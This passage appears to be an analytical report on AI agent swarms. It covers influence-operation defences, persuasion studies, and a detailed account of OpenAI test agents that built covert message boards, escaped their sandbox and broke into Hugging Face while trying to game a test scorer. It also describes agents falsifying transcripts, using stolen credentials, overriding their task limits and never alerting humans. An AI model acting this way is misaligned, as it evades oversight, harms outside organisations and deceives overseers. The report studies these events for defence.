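| Labelled counter-messages | Openly identified AI agents correct false claims | Governments could use them to suppress dissent |
| Commercial pressure | Platforms stop paying for fake engagement, and app stores drop those that refuse | Fake activity can raise a platform's income, so it may resist |
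| An international observatory | Researchers pool evidence and publish verified reports | Reports have no effect unless governments act on them |

Looking for coordination instead of judging what posts say is probably the proposal with the fewest drawbacks, since nobody has to decide what is true. It may still flag a real protest movement, whose members also post in bursts and repeat each other. Defenders could test the detectors on simulated swarms before real ones appear.

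### What the evidence on persuasion supports

Staff at Russia's Internet Research Agency wrote posts for false Twitter accounts during the 2016 American election. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the agency's material and that researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, but they think AI could overcome the limits of a campaign that depends on human labour. However, cheaper writing doesn't by itself solve the problem of reaching people who weren't already following such accounts.

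Simulations suggest that false accounts might spread low-quality posts more widely by joining communities. Truong, Lou and colleagues (2024), whom Schroeder and colleagues cite, modelled how posts spread through a network of followers taken from real data. Of the tactics they tried, getting real users to follow false accounts was the most likely to make low-quality posts go viral. This supports the second step of the argument but can't support the fourth, because the simulated users only pass posts on and have no opinions to change.

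In August 2024 OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind an Iranian operation that had used ChatGPT to write comments for social media and articles for websites posing as news outlets. Most of the social media posts OpenAI found had received few or no likes, shares or comments.

This is only weak evidence against swarms, because people ran the operation and it had nothing like thousands of adaptive personas. A swarm that worked well might also never be discovered.

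The largest experiment on covert persuasion, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert chatbot moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, because a chatbot can't force its users to sit through a political argument.

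The experiment tested one covert chatbot, so it doesn't show whether a swarm of personas could sway people by faking a majority. The chatbot's users know that they are talking to a single machine, and nothing in the conversation suggests that their neighbours agree with it. The experiment does show that constant access to people isn't enough to change their minds, which weakens the claim that a swarm would succeed simply by always being there.

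Researchers from the University of Zurich came closer to the conditions of a real platform when they secretly had AI accounts argue with users of a Reddit forum. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) examines the agents' tactics in the experiment, which the researchers discontinued. But people post in that forum to have their views challenged, and the accounts tried to win individual arguments rather than create a false majority.

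Even strong persuasive effects fade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), conversations with AI initially shifted opinions by 12.9 percentage points, compared with 7.3 for expert human persuaders. When the researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect had fallen to 1.9 points and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. A swarm could compensate by repeating its message, but it would have to keep people's attention throughout.

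In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) goes further and finds no evidence that AI's success in studies has carried over to the real world. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) also thinks real influence is harder to achieve than the studies suggest. He distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can examine, from manipulation, which deceives them. A false crowd is manipulation, so most of the experiments don't measure its effect.

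The proposed shields would probably work better if they showed readers what a group of accounts was trying to make them believe, and not only that a machine had written the posts. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested warnings on 60 British policy positions on which AI had already proved persuasive. A label had little effect, but telling people that the chatbot intended to persuade them, and showing them its instructions, reduced persuasion on all 60. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a general warning before the conversation also helped. Covert personas won't disclose their own instructions, so the platform would have to find the group before it could warn readers.

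### What a human director leaves for defenders

Threats that deter human fighters do little to deter an agent, but they can still deter the person who launched it. That person also has a motive, which helps defenders predict what a swarm will do next. The Russian espionage group wanted information about Ukraine and its drones, so a drone manufacturer could reasonably expect an attack and prepare for one. The Mexican case shows the limit of predicting from motive, since agents may find targets their operator never had in mind.

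Criminals also need to get paid. Anthropic described a Russian-speaking hacker who stole about 26 gigabytes of data from a company and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million, either from the victim or from other buyers. Banks and cryptocurrency exchanges may be able to stop or trace such a payment even if the agents hide well, whereas a spy paid by a government leaves no such trail.

AI can make some attacks harder to attribute, meaning that it is harder to work out who is responsible. Investigators used to treat a sophisticated attack as a sign of a state, but Anthropic says this no longer works because a lone hacker can now run one. Attackers can also hide behind stolen keys, the codes that let a program use an AI company's service and charge the work to the key's owner. One French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on other people's keys, mixing its traffic with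 the owners' own.

On the other hand, agents keep detailed records of their work. Investigators reconstructed the Mexican and Taiwanese attacks from files that the attackers' agents had produced or used. During the intrusion into Thailand's finance ministry, researchers found hundreds of files on a hacker's server, including the agent's logs, according to The Record's *Hackers used autonomous AI agent to spy on Thailand's finance ministry*. Operators also make ordinary mistakes, such as reusing an online nickname. These cases support the idea that capturing agents' records is one of the better ways to fight a swarm, although investigators in the Mexican case got the records only after months of theft.

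Mistakes in attribution could now have worse consequences. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* describes an American presidential memorandum of August 2026 that lets authorised companies, under federal control, carry out cyber operations against foreign criminals. Officials are to assume that a group has no connection to a foreign government unless intelligence agencies can clearly show one. That assumption is risky with groups like the students in Hunan, who had no obvious official role but collected military and policy material that matched the state's priorities. An attack on such a group might turn out to be an attack on a foreign government's contractors.

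**Sanctions and arrests** work on people who have something to lose. Sanctions can stop a criminal from spending stolen money abroad, or make a company afraid to sell services to an influence operation. They probably matter less to an intelligence officer who keeps their salary and home either way. Arrests require willing police, and Russian and Chinese authorities are seldom willing when the victims are foreign. But according to Anthropic, the students concentrated their hands-on intrusions on victims inside China, so Chinese police may have their own reasons to stop them.

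**Account bans** are faster than either and don't require anyone to know the operator's name. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It found that the most dangerous users now stand out more by how they organise agents than by technical skill. This helps a company decide which accounts to investigate first, because a way of working is harder to fake than a name.

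An operator loses little from a ban if the account was stolen. Hackers connected to ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, ran attacks for about three weeks using a key stolen from one of their victims. Criminals now trade in these keys, so police could affect many operators at once by shutting down the sellers.

Removing the operator may not stop the agents either. The students' programs kept looking for software flaws while their owners were away. Police who arrest someone running such agents also need the servers, passwords and payment accounts the agents depend on, or the attack may continue until the money runs out.

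## The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by about 700 AI agents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It intended each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined in breaking into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, though nobody had ordered the attack.

Most of what outsiders know about how the agents organised themselves comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had posted, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

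Many transcripts run to millions of tokens, so the researchers had AI agents do most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They made errors that the researchers sometimes took a long time to notice, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues warn that their account may therefore exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the swarm was, and they can't rule out that the model lied to them.

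### Why the agents wanted to cheat

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to break in and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. After the attack, OpenAI (2026) explained that it had run the test without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking because it wanted to measure the most its models could do. The agents worked in sandboxes, sealed-off environments with no direct internet access, and could install software only from an internal store that OpenAI ran.

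ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible because the specified flaw cannot be exploited. OpenAI's technical report counts 198 of 898 tasks, or 22 per cent, that no model has ever solved. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other.

About 95 per cent of the attackers ran an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI intended its models to collaborate through an official tool. But in May, an agent in training couldn't get a file it needed, so it left a note in the software store asking others to upload it. More agents began leaving notes there, and training then reinforced this use of improvised channels. OpenAI later found that serious cases of unauthorised communication had risen sharply over one of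 the model's training runs.

In July the agents worked out within hours how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool this scorer. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI hadn't set up such a check, so an agent could have passed just by submitting the calculated flag.

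This is probably the clearest real example of correlated failure in a swarm. Agents with the same training read the same paper, drew the same wrong conclusion, and did not correct it in 70,000 messages. They had trouble checking it because submitting an answer ended an agent's run. A defender might be able to mislead a swarm in the same way, with a false document about a network's defenses.

The agents hoped that Hugging Face held clues about the scorer. OpenAI and Hugging Face first said that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues looked at 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. The scorer was the main motive for about 60, and the solutions or records were for about 30. An AI made these judgements, and the researchers did not check them closely.

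Either way, the agents had a narrow goal. According to Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed to relate to such tests. A criminal with the same access would probably have taken far more.

### A message board that came back within a day

The board the agents used in July was a replacement. Agents had been leaving messages in the software store since May, and on 4 July their heavy use crashed it. OpenAI switched to a fresh copy on 6 July, erasing all the messages, and closed the routes it knew the agents had abused. It resumed testing the next day.

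The first agents in Wijk and colleagues' records started at about 21:00 on 7 July (all times are UTC). OpenAI dates the first message on a new board to 16:01 on 8 July, about 19 hours later. The agents had found a different way to post, by writing their messages as folder names.

These were new runs that could no longer read the old board. But OpenAI had trained their model during the weeks when that board existed, so the model had probably learned to look for such a channel. In mathematical models of damaged networks, the surviving members rebuild the links. Here a channel returned even though the defenders had deleted every message and stopped the agents that wrote them. Erasing a board may achieve little if the next agents can reach the same shared service and have learned to look for one another.

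Several agents independently invented a message board. Late on 8 July, an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841, unaware of the first board, started what became the main one by asking for help with an impossible task. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there.

### How one discovery drew in hundreds of agents

On the morning of 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed on the internet, and posted them to the board. About 19 hours later the same agent found a way to make a Hugging Face server reveal private files. A second agent did the same and posted instructions. Hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to join the attack, and the share of active agents taking part rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent in a few hours.

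Wijk and colleagues also looked at the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack. Over 90 per cent of them joined the attack, although some may have done so only briefly. Agents that reached the board later were even quicker to join.

Orders explain only a small part of this, since only 25 of the 100 agents from the busiest hour gave an assignment or a division of labour as a reason for joining. Most seem to have read about the discovery and moved towards it, as the Somali militia in Mogadishu gathered at the smoke of burning tyres. This resembles one of Arquilla and Ronfeldt's pulses, except that nobody chose when it would happen.

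At about 16:00 on 11 July another agent ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers. In under 13 hours the agents went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrator access to several groups of machines. They eventually ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets and copied four private collections of source code.

It is uncertain whether 700 agents achieved more than a few could have. A small number made the main discoveries, and one of them made the first two. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face said that most of the roughly 17,600 actions it recovered "failed" and "went nowhere". But the board let every agent start from the latest success, and Hugging Face thought that agents let an attacker test many more routes and replace failed ones much faster.

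Wijk and colleagues believe the agents on the board reached some milestones that even a long-running single agent probably would not have. Nobody has tested this by giving one agent the same amount of computing power. In *SwarmLeak*, swarms showed no advantage in that comparison. By 13 July the agents still had no general way to fool the scorer, which was the board's original purpose.

### Who gave the orders

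About ten hours after the main board began, a new agent announced that it had the same task as the founder and a much larger budget. The founder decided that the new agent could take over its research and sent it a file of notes. The new agent read the notes, saw which jobs it did not need to repeat, and began dividing the search for a way to cheat among hundreds of agents.

This handover suggests that a swarm may lose little when its coordinator changes, if the old one has time to write things down. But the founder chose to hand over and kept running for a while. A coordinator that a defender shuts down without warning could not do that.

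The successor was the best known of many coordinators on the board. It gave about 20 per cent of all assignments on 9 July and about 5 per cent by 11 July, when others were leading the attack on Hugging Face. It averaged about 10 per cent while it was active. It also influenced agents indirectly, because agents passed on parts of their assignments. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had at some point received work that could be traced back to it.

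Agents took on different jobs:

- Coordinators split up problems and named an "owner" for each one.
- Recruiters looked for agents willing to take part in risky experiments.
- Reviewers checked other agents' findings.
- Toolmakers packaged working methods so that others could use them.
- During the attack, agents divided into "lanes", each with its own part of Hugging Face to explore.

Leaving out files, only about one in 20 messages was an order, meaning a plan, an assignment, or an instruction such as "hold" or "stop". Over half shared information or ideas, and more than a quarter asked for something. These shares are rough, because a program sorted the messages by their opening words and some orders were probably inside replies.

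The board was an all-channel network, yet some agents had far more influence than others. Arquilla and Ronfeldt had doubted that a military swarm could do without central strategic control. The agent swarm had no commander with a view of the whole operation, but hundreds of agents still converged on one target. Coordination was easier because the agents shared their training and nearly all were trying to pass the same test.

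### Agents that gave up their own tasks

Some experiments on the test could end an agent's run or make it fail, so the successor had recruiters look for agents with little budget left and persuade them to volunteer. One agent promised to take part, then tried to delay by two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that the volunteer had already ruined its own chances and that the result could save hundreds of others. The volunteer seems to have gone ahead with the experiment.

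Many volunteers sacrificed less than it seems, because they had already seen the flag for their task and believed the scorer would fail them whatever they did. One that still had a very large budget reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." By contrast, the agent that first proposed one of these experiments pulled out minutes before its own turn because it thought the risk to its task was too high.

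Even so, many agents helped with no clear benefit to themselves, and Wijk and colleagues did not notice any that used the others' work without contributing. OpenAI's training for collaboration may explain this better than anything like loyalty does. An operator who wants expendable agents could presumably train or instruct them to behave the same way.

The swarm could also lose volunteers for nothing. On 9 July seven agents stopped within five minutes, probably because several had tried the same dangerous experiment. Another agent warned the rest in a single message not to repeat it, so the swarm learned from the loss almost at once.

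### Overwritten work, false names and few refusals

The agents' coordination often broke down. They used words such as "hold" and "veto" to protect shared work, but nothing forced other agents to obey. One agent found that another had overwritten its files despite a hold, and began writing about someone "reckless or malign". Another announced a risky plan, gave the others on the board about 40 seconds to object, and took their silence as consent.

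Sometimes the rules worked well. When the owner of an important file stopped answering and the file disappeared, a teammate tested its own copy, announced a countdown and uploaded the copy when no other agent objected. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate.

Bad predictions spread among the agents as easily as good information. The agents' environments sometimes restarted without warning, which could wipe out recent work. One agent inferred a regular interval from two waves of restarts and persuaded others to hurry before the next wave, which came much later than it had predicted.

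Anyone could post under any name, which led to trouble over mistaken identity. On 13 July an agent admitted it had accidentally posted as another and set off an action nobody wanted. Within about half an hour, an agent began signing its messages cryptographically so that others could check who wrote them. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent acted on a signed order without checking the signature.

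This is fairly good evidence that defenders could disrupt a swarm with forged messages, since an accidental impersonation affected a board that had run for more than four days without signatures. The incident also shows that defenders may have little time to use this tactic, because agents that notice a forged message can adopt signatures faster than most security teams can plan a forgery.

Very few agents refused to take part, although many wrote that the attack was outside their task and some wrote that it was unethical. One stayed out because it judged the activity malicious. Another kept using stolen credentials but would not restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the board for permission to email a real researcher for access to a private dataset. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people), and the third agent obeyed.

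No agent is known to have told a human what was happening. Wijk and colleagues used an AI to search all the transcripts, and it found only between three and six agents that considered doing so. Some thought reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it. A secret group of 1,200 people would probably contain someone willing to inform on the rest. OpenAI could perhaps get its agents to inform on each other by giving them an easy way to report problems and training them to use it, but a defender can't do that with a criminal's agents.

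### What happened when the coordinators stopped

A large share of the agents stopped simultaneously at about 01:30 on 12 July. By early that morning, all 11 agents that the researchers' AI had ranked as the main coordinators of the attack had stopped. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but they suspect that some outside process ended the runs, because no agent had mentioned a shared deadline.

Activity then fell. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the number of attackers' actions that Hugging Face recovered for each day:

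| Date in July | Recovered actions |
|---|---|
| 9 | 3,779 |
| 10 | 1,135 |
| 11 | 7,677 |
| 12 | 3,892 |
| 13, until 14:14 | 1,130 |

The swarm's activity may have declined because it lost its coordinators, because it also lost many ordinary members, or because the remaining agents had found little at Hugging Face about the scorer. The decline therefore doesn't show that removing the leaders worked. A proper test would stop 11 coordinators in one swarm and 11 ordinary agents in another, then compare how much each swarm did afterwards.

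The attack also continued without the 11. Agents copied Hugging Face's private source code early on 13 July, about 23 hours after the mass stop. A new coordinator had appeared by then. It directed work on OpenAI's software store and probably some of the remaining attack on Hugging Face.

The surviving agents could continue partly because the swarm kept so much outside its members' memories. Stolen credentials, instructions and tools were on the board, where any agent could find them. On 19 July, agents that ran a different OpenAI model and had taken no part in the earlier attack found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the store, and used them to regain administrator access. Defenders who shut down a swarm therefore also need to find and delete what it stored, and cancel every stolen credential.

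### Trust, training, fear and fatigue

Several methods of fighting human networks assume that members need time to trust each other. These agents read strangers' messages and started working with them within minutes, and two agents that had never communicated could recognise that they had the same task. Cutting one agent's links to its partners would have had little effect while it could still reach the board.

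New members also needed little training, because they could read what others had learned and download tools that already worked. But the board became so crowded that its list of messages was hard to load, a practical limit that fits Arquilla and Ronfeldt's warning about too much connection. Some agents made private mailboxes to cope. The first mailbox received no messages, but another agent had the same idea about five hours later, and that time it spread.

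The defenders could not exploit a fear of shutdown. Agents did weigh the loss of their remaining budget, but mostly as a lost chance to pass the test. Constant pressure also tires people, but OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer it let them work. The closest equivalent to fatigue is an agent running out of budget, which OpenAI controlled in this case. An outside defender would have to make the agents waste their budget.

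The agents' records revealed as much as the earlier cases suggested they would. Hugging Face recovered logs from a hijacked machine that the attackers had used as a base, and used an AI model to decipher most of the encrypted material. At OpenAI, investigators could read the agents' messages and reasoning directly, but reading it all took Wijk and colleagues about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free. Some agents had also learned to falsify parts of their transcripts, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contain small tests of this.

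### What the defenders missed and what they caught

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, it could have responded earlier to some of the signals.

| Date | What the defenders noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert about scanning inside OpenAI's research network, which staff traced to ExploitGym agents and their message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
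| 5 July | The software store had crashed, and someone had gained administrator control of it | OpenAI replaced the store and resumed tests two days later |
| By 13 July | Hugging Face's monitoring linked several suspicious signals | Hugging Face cut off the attackers |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity at OpenAI | OpenAI began stopping the test five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face and disabled 311 parts of the store that agents had used for messages |

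OpenAI's staff had time to investigate the early alerts and correctly identified the source on 27 June, so the early failures were not cases of saturation. The staff seem to have treated the agents' behaviour as a nuisance within a test. The incident-response leaders did not understand at the time that the agents were communicating, or why that mattered. More analysts would probably not have helped without a rule that unauthorised contact between agents is a reason to stop.

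According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), language models sorted through the company's security data, and connections between signals revealed the break-in. Hugging Face fixed the flaws that had let the attackers in, rebuilt the affected machines, and revoked and replaced the stolen credentials. It finished about 46 hours after the agents ran their first command on its servers. Most of that time fell on a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach someone within minutes on any day.

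Revoking credentials worked against every agent that held a copy. Some of the agents still running did not realise what had happened. One mistook the error for an overloaded service and decided to wait, while another reported on the board that its credential was dead. This supports attacking what all the agents depend on, although the swarm was already much smaller by then.

Hugging Face then had AI agents analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours rather than days. It first tried commercial models, but they refused because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator's requests from an attacker's. It then ran GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, on its own machines. The company advises other defenders to have such a model ready before an attack.

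Even with these logs, Hugging Face did not know who was behind the attack. In its first disclosure, the company described an autonomous system built from an agent framework but could not name the model. The source was identified partly by accident. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that OpenAI asked for credentials to be revoked and learned that they already had been. Until then, a government might have blamed a foreign state for an attack that nobody had ordered.

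### The case for independent layers

OpenAI's main security lesson is that every important protection needs several overlapping, independent controls, because agents can find a single gap very quickly. OpenAI's own test relied on the software store to keep agents off the internet, but every agent could also reach the store. Once the agents learned to misuse it, they had a way to talk to each other and a way out.

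Invented numbers show the value of independence. Suppose an attacker faces three controls and each misses one attempt in 100. If the controls fail independently, one attempt in a million gets past all three. But if all three rely on the same store, defeating it gets the attacker past them all, and the figure could be one in 100.

OpenAI's argument that agents would have to defeat all of a system's independent controls simultaneously is too optimistic when the agents share what they learn. If the first agent past a control can show the others how, the swarm needs about 100 attempts for each of three controls, or 300 altogether, instead of a million. Independent controls still help, but defenders have to close each gap soon after an agent finds it, or the swarm will get past the controls one at a time.

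OpenAI has also expanded a system that reads agents' reasoning for signs of cheating or hacking and can page staff at any hour. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI made it after the intrusion, when it knew what to look for. Only the company running a model can use this defence, because a victim can see the agents' actions but not their reasoning.

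### How typical this swarm was

A criminal in July 2026 could not easily have copied this swarm. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with far larger budgets than its customers can buy, and only about 1,200 joined the board. OpenAI has not published the exact budgets, so outsiders can't work out what the attack would have cost. The model that did most of the work was never for sale, and OpenAI has since restricted access to it.

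It also mattered that the agents lacked the software and standing instructions OpenAI uses in its products. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that these safeguards can make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task. They would hinder an operator who used an ordinary OpenAI account, but not one who ran a downloadable model.

Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also used the board and took part in the attack, so the behaviour wasn't limited to one unusual research model. They did, however, join a channel that the research model's agents had started. Wijk and colleagues add that people have reported improvised message boards among other companies' agents.

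This swarm was also inefficient in ways that a deliberate attacker could avoid. An operator could give agents a secure channel from the start, tell them which target mattered and stop them from wasting days on an imaginary scorer. OpenAI expects criminals and states to build more sophisticated groups of agents soon. OpenAI sells AI for defence and so has something to gain from that warning, but the intrusion lends it some support, since OpenAI's own agents carried it out without anyone planning it.

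### The incidents at Anthropic and Meta

After OpenAI's disclosure, other companies checked their own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 runs found six in which Claude broke into real systems, affecting three organisations. A testing environment had internet access by mistake, and Anthropic had told the agents that everything they could reach was a simulation.

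Anthropic describes these agents as separate runs that used basic techniques, and it describes no communication between them, so they were not a swarm. Four of the six still attacked the same company, because its web address matched the name of a fictional target. The victim of such an attack might reasonably suspect coordination, but the cause here was that copies of one model had the same task and made the same mistake. An investigator could check for coordination by looking at whether something one agent learned later turned up in another's actions.

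Meta disclosed a similar incident on 5 August. A spokesperson for Irregular, which ran the test, attributes it to the same test-environment fault that Anthropic had reported (The Star, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and describes a breach of one outside organisation. These accounts concern a single model and show no sign of agents working together.

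The two victims that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions, whereas Hugging Face detected the swarm within days. Hugging Face may have had better monitoring, but hundreds of agents also leave far more traces than one. An attacker who adds agents to find a way in faster may therefore be easier to detect.
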